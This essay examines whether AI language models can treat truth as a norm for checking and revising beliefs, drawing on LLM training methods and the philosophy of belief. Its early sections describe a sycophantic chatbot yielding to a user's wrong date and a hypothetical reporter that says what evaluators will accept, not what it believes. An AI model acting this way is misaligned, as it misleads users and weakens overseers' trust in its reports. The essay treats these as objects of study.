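# Whether AI systems can hold truth as a norm for checking and revising their beliefs

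## What the question asks and how language models are made

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people who ask them for facts often get true answers. Many philosophers hold that truth is the standard a belief has to meet, so someone who finds that one of their beliefs is false has reason to drop it, whether or not anyone likes that. Whether a language model can treat truth as a standard in this way depends partly on what that requires and partly on how the model works.

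Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Suez Canal opened, and it answers 1859, the year digging began. The user correctly objects that the canal opened in 1869, and the chatbot apologises and withdraws its answer.

The system may have withdrawn the false date, 1859, for several reasons. The objection may have prompted it to check the date again, and what the model had learned about the canal counted against 1859. The system may also have treated the objection itself as evidence. People who correct a date have often just looked it up, so a listener with nothing else to go on would be right to move some way towards 1869. Or human raters may have given agreeable replies higher marks during training, which taught the model to agree. These causes can also combine in a single reply, and the wording of the reply can be the same in every case.

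Suppose instead that the chatbot starts with 1869 and the user insists on 1859. A system that checks the date against what it has learned should keep its answer, while one that learned to agree should give in as readily as before. A system that weighs the objection as evidence could do either, depending on how strong the objection seems compared with its other evidence. The wording of the objection also matters. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the user's stance ("I think you are wrong") from the answer the user supplies. Saying only "you are wrong" gives the chatbot a reason to check again, while supplying a date also gives it an answer to copy.

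A model is not necessarily wrong to change its answer when a user objects. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the user may be pointing out a real flaw. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) propose judging a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer is right. Credible evidence can point to a wrong answer, and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. The canal did open in 1869, but that alone does not show that the chatbot had good support for changing its answer. The new answer also does not fully show what lies behind it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) treats the current answer as half the test and the model's response to new evidence as the other half. Here, that evidence might be an encyclopedia entry or a second user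 who swears it was 1867.

The chatbot can be described in three ways, which differ in strength. Meeting a standard means behaving as it requires, for whatever reason. A chatbot that ends on 1869 meets the standard of truth on this point even if it got there by flattering the user. A system is regulated for truth when the processes that form, keep and drop its beliefs respond to signs of truth, whether or not it has the concept of truth. A radio-controlled clock works similarly. It picks up a time signal and resets its hands when they have drifted, though nobody thinks it cares about being accurate. Holding truth as a norm means treating truth as one's own measure of correctness, and correcting oneself because one falls short of it. A historian does this when she finds 1859 in her own page proofs and strikes it out. Accounts differ on what holding a norm requires beyond regulation, and on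 some of them no amount of regulation would be enough.

A belief here is a state of taking something to be true that guides what its holder says, infers and does. Beliefs come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so a person who is unsure of the canal's date might have a credence of 0.7 in 1869 and 0.2 in 1859. A norm is a standard that sorts things into correct and incorrect. Under the truth norm, a belief is correct if and only if its content is true. Monitoring means assessing one's own cognitive performance, such as noticing that one is shaky on nineteenth-century dates. Control means acting on that assessment, such as by looking up the date. Revision means changing a belief or credence in response to new information or a detected error.

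### From text to a trained model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the dominant design, every layer has an attention step that updates each token's vector with information from other tokens in the text. The model then outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which is its estimate of how likely that token is to come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which "be" might get the highest probability. The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building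 the reply one token at a time.

When the chatbot wrote 1859, it may also have given 1869 a fair amount of probability. Whether that probability is a credence is a separate question, because a credence attaches to a claim and the chatbot assigns the probability to a string of characters.

The weights get their values in training. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, the network reads text from the web, books, code and other documents and predicts each next token. Its weights are then adjusted to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Modern models often train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, and laboratories gather and filter ten to twenty times as much text as they use. Predicting text on this scale requires more than familiarity with common phrases. *The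 Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution, which a model needs some grasp of multi-digit multiplication to continue well. For this reason, Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a system only predicts tokens because it learned by predicting them, an error they call the redescription fallacy. Still, the target in pretraining is the text as people wrote it, which sometimes includes errors such as the claim that the canal opened in 1859.

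The result is a base model, which continues documents but does not yet answer questions. Lambert shows this by giving two models the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base version of Llama 3.1 names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and John McCain, as a list on the web might. Tülu 3, a model with further training, replies in full sentences and adds the dates of Bush's two terms.

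That further training is post-training, and it usually starts with demonstrations. The developer collects prompts with good replies and trains the model to predict the replies. Then come ratings. People see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one, and from many such choices the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score r. The scores are fitted so that

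P(reply A beats reply B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 2 between the scores corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 that a rater prefers A. In the canal case, A might be the reply that gives way to the user and B one that politely stands by its date. Next, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to increase

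E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y a reply, π the model in training and π_ref the model as it was before this stage. KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily training penalises that difference, so that the model's scores rise without it changing too much. Direct preference optimisation, a later method that needs less computation, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. With either method, truth affects training only to the extent that the raters noticed it and preferred it.

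Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, does this in *Claude's Constitution*, whose primary author is Amanda Askell. It is used in training and written mainly for Claude to read. Askell and colleagues include honesty under being "broadly ethical" and say that by helpfulness they do not mean pleasing the user. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which covers default behaviour on honesty and factuality, among many other topics, according to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Such principles can enter training through the ratings, because models now make many of the comparisons that people used to make, and a developer can give the judging model a written standard to apply.

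For some tasks, nobody needs to rate the model's answers, because a program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests, and use the result as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training recipes combine all these methods, as in the openly documented Olmo 3 models, whose training *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes stage by stage. After pretraining, the models go through a mid-training stage, an extension to longer texts and a round of demonstrations that contain written-out reasoning. Training then splits into two branches, Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think. Both go through preference optimisation and checked tasks, but Olmo 3 Instruct gets ordinary demonstrations first.

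### What changes during a conversation

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, consists of ordinary tokens, which become input for every token after them. A model can therefore work through a problem in more steps than one pass through the network allows. In response to the user's objection, it might write that the digging began in 1859 and took about ten years, and from that work out the date 1869.

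Language models can also use tools. To search the web or run code, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the software around it carries it out and pastes the result into the text. A chatbot with a search tool can look things up instead of relying on what it learned in training or what the user tells it.

The weights don't change during this exchange, because only further training alters them. The objection, the reasoning, the search result and the apology are text in the conversation, and they change the next answer because the network takes them as input. Shapira and colleagues call this kind of change "in-context updating". If another user opens a new conversation and asks about the Suez Canal, the model starts from the same probabilities as before and may well answer 1859 again. Some products keep notes from earlier conversations, but those notes are also given to the model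 as text.

### Where a belief could be

Whether the chatbot revised a belief depends on where its beliefs are, if it has any. They could be in the weights, as information about the canal that is available to the model in every conversation. In that case, the chatbot revised no belief when it withdrew the claim, because the weights did not change.

A model's beliefs could instead be in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how activations carry information forward. For each token, each attention head (one of several parallel units within an attention step) stores two vectors, an index entry and its content, which later tokens look up. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links, because 8 heads in each of 80 layers reach back to 100 earlier positions.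 Activations do change when the user objects, but they are short-lived. When a conversation moves to another server, that server usually rebuilds them by running the transcript through the network again. This gives nearly the same numbers if the model is the same and quite different ones if it is not.

A belief might be stored in a model's weights or activations. Philosophers have also asked whose belief it would be, and several answer that it would belong to something that exists only in a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation on whatever hardware, as one strong candidate. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, assigns "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities bound to conversation threads. A thread can continue after the model is changed, but Beckmann and Butlin think a virtual instance cannot. On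 either view, the same entity said 1859 and now says 1869, so it may have changed its mind.

Another candidate is a character. Marks and colleagues hold that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many people and fictional characters, and that post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly talk to. They say that attributing beliefs to the network may be fraught, but that it is sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as readers attribute beliefs to a character in a novel and not to its author. This view leaves open whether there is one Assistant across all conversations or a new one in each, and the answer to the canal case depends on which is right. Illusionists, as Keeling and Street (2026) describe them, reject the view because they think the characters are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states, a position the philosopher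 Jonathan Birch defends.

Experiments can test part of this dispute. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a single hidden number between 0 and 1. They infer this number from a model's answers to some prompts and use it to predict its answers to others. To compare candidates for what holds a belief, they let a model reason for a while, then branch the conversation into several continuations and check how closely the beliefs inferred from each branch agree.

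### Truthfulness, honesty and truth-seeking

Truthfulness means saying true things, while honesty means saying what one believes. If the chatbot believed 1859 when it gave that answer, it was honest but wrong. If it still believed 1859 when it changed its answer to 1869 to placate the user, the new answer was true but dishonest.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, builds on this difference. It defines a lie as a statement that departs from what the model believes, made with the intent that the hearer accept it, and it measures factual accuracy separately. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI weather reporter that receives readings of temperature, rain and wind, and has to answer whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. An honest reporter gives its best guess, which may be wrong.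 A different reporter might give whatever answer its human evaluators would mark as true. Its answers are true as long as the evaluators are right, but it is not reporting its beliefs.

Honesty is the harder of the two to check, because checking it requires an independent way to find out what the model believes. Where researchers have no such method, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), honesty has no operational definition. An observer who sees only the false date cannot tell whether the system is dishonest or incompetent.

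Truth-seeking is trying to get one's beliefs right. The section of OpenAI's Model Spec called "Seek the truth together" describes it as something a model does with its user. It is distinct from both of the others, since a person may report every belief faithfully without checking any of them, and a spy may research the facts carefully and then lie about them. In the canal case, a truth-seeking system would respond to the objection by looking for grounds on either side, running a search if it could, and noticing that 1859 is the date of something else. A norm for checking and revising beliefs applies at this stage, before the system gives the user its new answer.

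## Truth as the standard of correct belief

Under the truth norm, a false belief is incorrect. Hardly anyone denies that something is wrong with a false belief, but philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it and whether it follows that anyone ought to believe, or stop believing, anything.

The slogan at the centre of the debate, that beliefs aim at truth, comes from Bernard Williams's 1973 essay *Deciding to believe*. Williams had in mind ordinary factual beliefs, such as that it is raining or that a certain substance is salt. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, he meant three fairly modest things by the slogan. Beliefs, unlike many other states of mind, can be assessed as true or false. To believe that p, where p is any claim, is to believe that p is true. And to say "I believe that p" is to claim, in a qualified way, that p is true. This last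 point helps to explain why it sounds absurd to say "I believe that it is raining, but it is not raining", even though the sentence contains no contradiction and would be true of anyone who wrongly believed it was raining.

*Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard course handout, objects that the first two of these points do not distinguish belief, because they also hold for imagining and supposing. Someone who imagines being president imagines that it is true, and what she imagines is in fact false. If beliefs aim at truth in a way that daydreams do not, that aim must involve more than these two points.

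### Believing at will

Williams used the slogan to explain why people cannot simply decide to believe something. He thought the reason lay in what a belief is, whereas Hume had attributed it to how people happen to be made. *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* illustrates Hume's view with hiccups, which people cannot control at will either.

Suppose someone offers a historian a large prize for believing by midnight that the Suez Canal opened in 1859. She knows it opened in 1869. If she could acquire the belief at will, she could do so whether or not it was true, and she would know this. So she could hardly think of it beforehand as a belief, "something purporting to represent reality", in Williams's words. Afterwards she would have to believe that the canal opened in 1859 while knowing that she had come to believe it for the money.

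The handout treats these as two arguments and finds gaps in both. The argument about what happens beforehand depends on an ambiguity. Willing to believe something "irrespective of its truth" may mean willing oneself to believe it while not caring whether it is true, which does sound impossible, or it may mean willing an ordinary belief for reasons unrelated to its truth, which is all the historian is trying to do. The argument needs the first meaning for one premise and the second for another. The argument about what happens afterwards assumes that people who can believe at will must be able to catch themselves having done it. But people know that they forget things, even though nobody can know of a particular fact that they have currently forgotten it. The handout gives the obvious reply that forgetting is not an action, and people normally do know what they are doing.

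Williams's argument also does not rule out indirect ways of acquiring a belief. Pascal advised would-be believers to go to mass and keep company with the faithful, and a hypnotist might be able to induce the belief in the historian. The argument may therefore not show that believing at will is impossible in principle. But any account of belief has to explain why the prize gives the historian an excellent reason to want the belief yet does nothing to persuade her.

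### Truth as a goal or a function

On the teleological reading, beliefs literally aim at truth, because truth is a goal of the believer or a function of the system that produces the beliefs. J. David Velleman's version starts from a broader attitude, acceptance, which means regarding something as true. Believing, assuming and imagining are all kinds of acceptance, and all can move people to act. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief*, another Harvard handout in the same 2011 series, retells Velleman's example of a child playing at being an elephant. She moves her arm towards a chair, pretending that her arm is a trunk and the chair is a pail of water. She acts as if there were water in front of her, though she does not believe there is.

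Velleman distinguishes belief from other kinds of acceptance by its aim. On his account, to believe that p is to accept p with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. A mathematician may instead assume that there is a largest prime number in order to derive a contradiction, and drop the assumption once she has derived it. A child pretending to be an elephant keeps pretending for as long as the game is fun. The falsity of what they accept does not count against accepting it in either case.

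Belief can aim at truth in two ways. A person may intend to accept something only if it is true, as a juror does. Or natural selection, education or both may have shaped some part of her mind to ensure this. Velleman's account needs the second way because most beliefs arise without any intention, as when someone hears a kettle and believes that it is boiling. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, who also defends the teleological reading, treats the intention as primary. For him, believing in the full sense is accepting something with the purpose of getting its truth value right. States that arise automatically count as beliefs because they would, to some degree, serve the purpose of someone who set out to form a belief in that sense.

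*Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* collects counterexamples to Velleman, which it credits to Rosen. In one, a teacher tells a student to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The student then intends to imagine things only if they are true, but does not thereby believe them. The student can imagine that a regiment held its ground without picturing it, so the case can't be dismissed as one of forming mental pictures without accepting anything. Other cases suggest that aiming at truth isn't necessary for belief either. Creatures that sprang into existence fifteen years ago, with minds that nothing had designed, would presumably have beliefs by now. People may also have evolved to overestimate their own popularity, a tendency that does not serve truth. Velleman replies to the popularity case that other mechanisms can pull a belief away from the truth as long as truth-seeking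 ones also influence it, and even vain people can eventually notice evidence that they are unpopular.

David Owens (2003) argues in *Does belief have an aim?* that belief lacks the kind of purpose that guessing has. Guessing aims at the truth, since someone who does not mean to guess right is not guessing. Suppose a quizmaster offers $1 million for correctly answering whether the earth's population is greater than 7 billion. A contestant with no evidence should still guess, because she is certain to lose the money if she stays silent. She weighs her aim of being right against her other aims, and the prize leads her to guess. A prize for believing has no such effect, as the historian found. People also choose when to stop thinking and guess, but they do not choose when to become convinced.

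Steglich-Petersen replied that people do weigh the aim of belief, but in other kinds of deliberation than the one Owens describes. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2017) side with Owens in *Another Defence of Owens's Exclusivity Objection to Beliefs Having Aims*. Either way, the objection is much stronger against conscious purposes than against functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood even though nobody weighs that function against their other plans. Another objection, that people often form beliefs they would rather not have, is also much stronger against conscious purposes. Someone who overhears how a film ends believes it at once, even though she wanted to find out in the cinema. She had no goal of learning the ending, but her hearing and memory did what they normally do.

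### Truth as what makes a belief correct

Ralph Wedgwood reads the slogan that belief aims at truth as a figurative way of stating the truth norm. "Beliefs are not little archers armed with little bows and arrows", he wrote in 2002, in a passage Whiting quotes in *Truth* (2013). On his reading, this norm is part of what a belief is, much as the rules of chess are part of what a chess move is. The norm applies even to beliefs that fail to meet it, which is why false beliefs are mistakes.

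This standard gives another way to distinguish belief from similar attitudes. The mathematician makes no mistake in assuming something false, and the child makes no mistake about the pail, but either would be wrong if she believed what she accepts. A guess, however, is also correct only if it is true, so correctness alone cannot distinguish belief from every other attitude.

Paul Boghossian and Nishi Shah hold that the standard is part of the concept of belief, so that thinking of a state as a belief involves thinking of it as correct only if true. In *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, McHugh and Whiting use the example of water to explain how this differs from Wedgwood's claim. Being H₂O is part of the nature of water, but people had the concept of water long before they knew any chemistry.

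Shah's main argument begins with how people decide what to believe. When a president announces that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction, a listener may ask, "Should I believe that?" The listener then immediately turns to whether Iraq has the weapons, and the answer settles whether to believe the president's claim. Philosophers call this transparency. Assuming and imagining do not work this way. Whether Iraq has the weapons does not settle whether to assume, for planning purposes, that it does.

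A teleological account has trouble explaining this because beliefs also respond to things other than evidence. A mother may go on believing in her son's innocence largely because the alternative is unbearable. A teleologist must therefore decide how strictly evidence has to control a state for it to be a belief. If loose control is enough, the mother's state can be a belief, but it is unclear why she gives her comfort no weight when she consciously asks herself whether to believe that he is innocent. Requiring strict control would explain that, but then her state would not be a belief.

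Velleman, who had earlier derived the standard of correctness from the aim, came to accept this argument and developed a combined view with Shah. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) hold that to conceive of an attitude as a belief is to think that it is regulated for truth, at least to some extent, and that it is correct if and only if it is true. Because this regulation can be loose, the mother's wishes can influence what she believes. But when she asks whether to believe that her son is innocent, she uses the concept of belief and so applies the standard of correctness, and only considerations that bear on his guilt can answer her question. People form many of their beliefs without asking whether to hold them, so other influences often have a chance to affect what they believe.

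The weakness of this view is that it gives so much power to a norm, when people knowingly break norms they accept. A guest who thinks one should assert only what is true may still tell the host that a bad dinner was delicious. The view needs to explain why accepting a norm of truth for belief should exclude every other consideration when accepting one for assertion does not. Steglich-Petersen (2014) argues that the whole debate rests on the false presupposition that transparency arises because the concept of belief frames the deliberation. Without that presupposition, he thinks, a weaker and more plausible truth aim can account for the norms of belief and of deliberation. The combined view does usefully separate regulation from correctness, since how a state is controlled does not by itself settle how it ought to turn out. It also leaves open whether holding a standard requires a concept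 of belief, which is the subject of the next section.

Some philosophers think that belief needs neither an aim nor a norm. David Armstrong and Robert Stalnaker identify beliefs by how they combine with desires to produce action, which fits Frank Ramsey's comparison of beliefs to a map by which people steer. The usual objection is that states other than belief can also guide action, as in the example of the child with the pail. Hamid Vahid offers a compromise on which believing a claim differs from assuming it only in that the believer regards it as true for its own sake, rather than for the sake of an argument.

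### What the norm requires

"Correct" describes a belief, and it is not obvious what it asks of a believer. The natural first attempt to say so is this:

One ought to believe that p if and only if p.

This formula is far too demanding. It implies that people ought to have a true belief about how many blades of grass are on their neighbour's lawn. Some truths are also too large for a human mind to hold, such as Whiting's example of the combined dimensions and masses of every grain of sand on the beaches of Cornwall. If people ought to do only what they can do, nobody is obliged to believe truths like these.

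Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi found a problem that greater mental capacity would not solve. Consider the claim "it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining". It could easily be true on some night when everyone is asleep or indoors. A norm that requires people to believe what is true would then require them to believe this claim. But anyone who believes it also believes that it is raining, which makes the claim false. The claim can be true, and people can perhaps believe it, but not both at once. Roy Sorensen calls such claims blindspots.

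One could keep only half of the formula:

One ought to believe that p only if p.

This formula causes no trouble with grass or with blindspots, because it never requires anyone to believe anything. But it doesn't forbid any beliefs either. If p is false, it follows only that there is no duty to believe p, and people may do things they have no duty to do, such as whistle. A person who is sure that the canal opened in 1859 could accept the formula and keep that belief even if it is false.

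Another repair applies "ought" to the whole condition, so that one ought to make it the case that one believes p if and only if p. This requires belief to match fact, but someone who falsely believes that the door is open could achieve a match by opening it, so it does not follow that she ought to drop the belief. The blindspot problem also remains. When it is raining and nobody believes that it is, neither believing that whole claim nor refraining from believing it will produce a match. The rain would have to stop, or somebody would have to notice it.

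Daniel Whiting's proposal replaces duty with permission:

One may believe that p if and only if p.

One ought not to believe p if p is false. If p is true, one may believe it but does not have to, so no one is obliged to count blades of grass. This asymmetry seems right to Whiting, who compares beliefs with maps. A map of the London Underground that put Waterloo on the Victoria line would be a bad map, but the real one is no worse for leaving out Chicago. When failing to believe a truth is a fault, the reason is something other than its truth. For example, a British driving instructor's job requires knowing which side of the road people drive on.

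The blindspot is still an awkward case, because on the rainy night people are permitted to believe it, but anyone who did so would have a belief that is not permitted. Whiting once called this "rather fishy" and considered adding a special clause to exclude such claims, but he later found the clause ad hoc. His present answer is that people have the permission only in situations where the claim is true, and nobody believes it in any of those situations, so nobody ever has both the permission and the belief.

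A still weaker norm keeps only the prohibition that one may believe p only if p. Blindspots are no problem for this norm, because it doesn't permit any beliefs. But a person could comply with it perfectly by believing nothing. William James, whom Engel (2007) quotes on this point in *Belief and Normativity*, saw that knowing the truth and avoiding error are two separate commandments. Someone who cares only about avoiding error will check the beliefs she has but never look for better ones.

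All these formulas treat belief as all or nothing. For credences, or degrees of belief, *Against the Truth Norm* gives the corresponding requirement as a credence of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. People with ordinary evidence never meet this requirement, but they can be closer to it or further from it. A credence of 0.7 in the claim that the canal opened in 1869 is 0.3 below the required 1. In accuracy-first epistemology, philosophers try to derive all the rules of rational belief from this distance. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. If distance is the sum of the squared errors, hers will be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. With a credence of 0.5 in each, it would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 in either case. Her credences are irrational because others are certain to be closer to the truth, and she can work this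 out without any evidence about the weather.

*Against the Truth Norm* nevertheless argues that no such norm exists, because blindspots are much more common than they look. Everyone lacks certainty in some truth. The norm requires them to be certain of that truth and certain that they are not certain of it, but anyone who met both demands would be wrong about the second. If the ideal is instead to be omniscient whatever the world is like, then people ought to believe that they are omniscient, although they know they are not. They would also have no duty to believe that there are cats, since one could be omniscient in a world without cats. The paper rejects weaker norms too, and suggests that accurate beliefs might be valuable even if no one is required to have them.

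That suggestion is close to the statement that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. None of the cases refutes this statement, because it only classifies the beliefs people have and does not prescribe which ones to acquire. Whether such a classification amounts to a norm is a separate question.

### The no-guidance argument

In *Against Content Normativity* (2009), Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss accept that beliefs are correct or incorrect, but they think this fact is "by itself normatively innocent" and does not make truth a norm for belief. A norm is something a person can follow, and they argue that nobody can follow a norm of truth.

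A person can follow the rule "take an umbrella when it is raining" by finding out whether it is raining and, if it is, picking up the umbrella. To follow the norm "believe that it is raining when it is raining", she must again find out whether it is raining. But once she has found out, she already has a belief on the matter. Whether she has concluded that it is raining or that it is dry, applying the norm leads her only to the belief she already holds.

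Steglich-Petersen first objected that this confuses what a norm is about with what a person must believe in order to apply it. A person needs a belief about the rain to apply the umbrella rule, but the rule is about the rain itself. Likewise, under the truth norm, whether a belief is correct depends on the facts, so a person who misjudges the weather has violated the norm even if she cannot tell. In *The Truth Norm and Guidance* (2010), Glüer and Wikforss denied making that mistake. They had meant that the norm cannot influence which beliefs people form, because people can apply it only after they have formed the belief.

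Steglich-Petersen, in *The No Guidance Argument*, answers this by imagining a person who follows a norm that permits only beliefs that are pleasant to hold. Asked whether p, she investigates how it would feel to believe p, finds that it would be unpleasant, and does not form the belief. Had she followed the truth norm, she would have investigated p, perhaps found it true, and ended up believing it. So the truth norm changes what she investigates and can change what she believes, even though it doesn't help her find out whether p.

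Glüer and Wikforss replied that this sort of influence is too broad to count as guidance by a norm in the ordinary sense. They also did not see how appealing to the truth norm could show that it, rather than the pleasantness norm, is valid. The second point seems fair, since a norm cannot be used to establish its own validity. The first looks partly like a dispute about the word "guidance". A historian who asks when a canal opened will consult different sources from one who asks which date her editor would like, and different things will lead her to correct her answer. Her understanding of the question therefore affects her beliefs, even though she need never reason from the norm to a conclusion about the canal.

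### Evidence and knowledge

Many who accept the no-guidance argument's main point say that the truth norm guides indirectly. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, gives examples of rules that would help someone who wanted to avoid error, such as believing p only if one's informants are experts. One can find out whether they are experts without having made up one's mind about p, so following the rule is not circular. Rules about evidence in general could likewise be means to an end that people cannot aim at directly.

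Norms of evidence would still be separate from the goal of true belief, because good evidence can mislead and bad evidence can lead to a true belief by luck. Owens illustrates this with guesses. Guessing that 98% of Americans voted in the last presidential election is silly, given what is known of earlier ones, even if the guess turns out to be right. Guessing that it will rain in the centre of Manchester within two weeks is sensible, even if it stays dry. Beliefs can likewise be assessed by whether they are true, under the truth norm, and by how the believer reached them, under norms of evidence.

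Owens thinks the means-and-end story would be a good explanation if belief really had an aim. It would explain why evidence is relevant to belief and a prize for believing is not. But it would also have to explain how much evidence is enough, which seems to depend on other considerations. Someone may have evidence that favours a defendant's guilt and still have to decide whether it is strong enough to make up her mind. Owens thinks that depends partly on how much is at stake. Revision raises the same problem. A person who discovers that several of her beliefs contradict one another knows that at least one is false, but the truth norm doesn't identify which. If one of them has clearly weak support, she should give it up. If none has, it may be reasonable to keep the inconsistent set for now, because abandoning all of it would mean losing too many beliefs she needs.

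Donald Davidson would have dropped truth from the account. He wrote that "We do not aim at truth but at honest justification", and he thought that calling truth a norm gained nothing. But a justified belief can still be false, and someone who learns that hers is false says that she had good reasons for it but was wrong.

Others find truth too weak a standard. In 2000, Timothy Williamson brought to prominence the view that people should believe only what they know, and that a belief that falls short of knowledge is a kind of "botched knowing". One argument for this view starts from the oddness of saying "it is raining, but I don't know that it is", which suggests that people should assert only what they know. If judging is a sort of inward assertion, then people should also believe only what they know.

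Williamson also gives the case of John, who sees a zebra at the zoo and believes that it is one. He does not realise that the zoo has replaced most of its other animals with disguised farm animals. His belief is reasonable but true only by luck, and most people would say that he does not know it is a zebra. Williamson thinks that John needs an excuse for his belief, and that a person needs an excuse only if something has gone wrong. Defenders of the truth norm reply that the error is in John's background belief that the animals in this zoo are generally what they look like, which is false. Velleman objects more generally that if knowledge were the standard, we could not explain why even a lucky true belief is correct.

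The two standards mostly recommend the same conduct for checking and revising beliefs. If somebody tells John about the disguises, he has reason to look harder at the zebra on either view. The standards differ over lottery tickets. Jane believes that her ticket will lose, thinks the belief justified, and admits that she does not know it. Critics of the knowledge norm, such as Aidan McGlynn, see nothing unreasonable in this. Defenders answer that the norm governs outright belief, and that Jane is only very confident. With a credence close to 1, she can say everything she needs to. This part of the dispute is hard to separate from the question of what an outright belief is.

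### Whether belief needs a norm of its own

David Papineau rejects all these candidates. He agrees that people often ought to seek the truth, but holds that the reasons are never specific to belief. Doctors have a moral duty to find out what cures diseases, just as drivers have a moral duty to drive carefully, and no one thinks the drivers' duty requires a special category of norms for driving. Papineau wants accurate information about Tottenham Hotspur's fixtures because he follows the club. Some people have reason to seek historical or scientific truth simply because they value it for its own sake. He had already traced norms of judgement to moral and personal values in *Normativity and Judgement* (1999).

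Where no such value is present, Papineau sees nothing wrong with a false belief. If someone muddles the names of the kings of ancient Assyria but never acts on the mistake or tells anyone, no harm is done. His hardest case is another John, whose family is prone to an untreatable cancer. John has the cancer, but he feels well, believes that he doesn't have it, and never bothers to take the simple test. His false belief spares him a good deal of misery. If the truth would make no practical difference to anybody, Papineau thinks that John has done nothing wrong.

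Words such as "unjustified" and "irrational" seem to count against this view, since they apply to John's belief however much it benefits him. Papineau compares them with the vocabulary of chess. Moving the queen may be a player's best move, but if she does not care about winning, and winning would badly upset her opponent, it does not follow that she ought to make it. Calling the move "best" presupposes that winning matters, just as calling a belief "unjustified" presupposes that avoiding error matters. He adds that a special norm of belief would be hard to weigh against anything else. If there is no answer to how serious John's lapse would have to be to outweigh his peace of mind, it is doubtful that the norm bears on what he should do.

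Wedgwood's side can reply that without the norm there would be no beliefs to value. Papineau answers that even if norms of some kind did make beliefs what they are, no genuine "ought" would follow. McHugh and Whiting find a position between the two in Rosen, on which beliefs are ordinary psychological states with nothing normative in their make-up, but are subject to norms, as many other things are. The debate shows no sign of ending, and on the closely related question of whether the contents of thoughts are normative, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* reports "little consensus".

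Owens's scepticism is different and more limited. He denies that a purpose built into believing explains why beliefs are correct or incorrect, or why people ought to respect the evidence, but he does not deny that either is so. If he is right, the authority of evidence needs some other source.

Papineau's view takes away more, but most of what one would want to know about a believer remains. Beliefs are still true or false, the processes that produce them still respond to evidence well or badly, and people still differ in how much they care about getting a given matter right. A historian who strikes 1859 from her proofs as the year the canal opened is, for Papineau, holding herself to a standard that comes from her profession, her readers or her own curiosity. We can still ask whether she has that standard and how reliably she acts on it. But if she did not care when the canal opened, and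 nothing depended on it, she would not be failing at anything merely by having the date wrong.

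## What it takes to hold a standard rather than merely meet it

A thermostat can get the temperature wrong. With a lamp beside its sensor, it may read 24 °C in a room at 15 °C and leave the heating off. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in 1979 that it can make sense to ascribe beliefs even to a machine this simple, such as the belief that the room is too hot. Even if he was right, the thermostat does nothing to correct a false belief, because it adjusts the room and never its own reading. A radio-controlled clock corrects its own hands, but it cannot check whether the time signal is right. By contrast, a historian who doubts a date in her proofs can also doubt the encyclopedia she checks it against.

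Philosophers disagree about which of these differences matter, partly because they ask different questions. Donald Davidson asked what it takes to have any beliefs at all, while Joëlle Proust asks how creatures guide their own thinking. An account can set strict conditions for belief and explain little about caring, or the reverse.

### The concept of error

In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken. This takes a grasp of the difference between true and false belief, which he thought a creature could get only by interpreting the speech of others. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, breaks the argument into three premises:

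1. A creature with any propositional attitudes (states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is so) has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature with the concept of belief has language.

It follows that creatures without language have no beliefs, hopes or fears.

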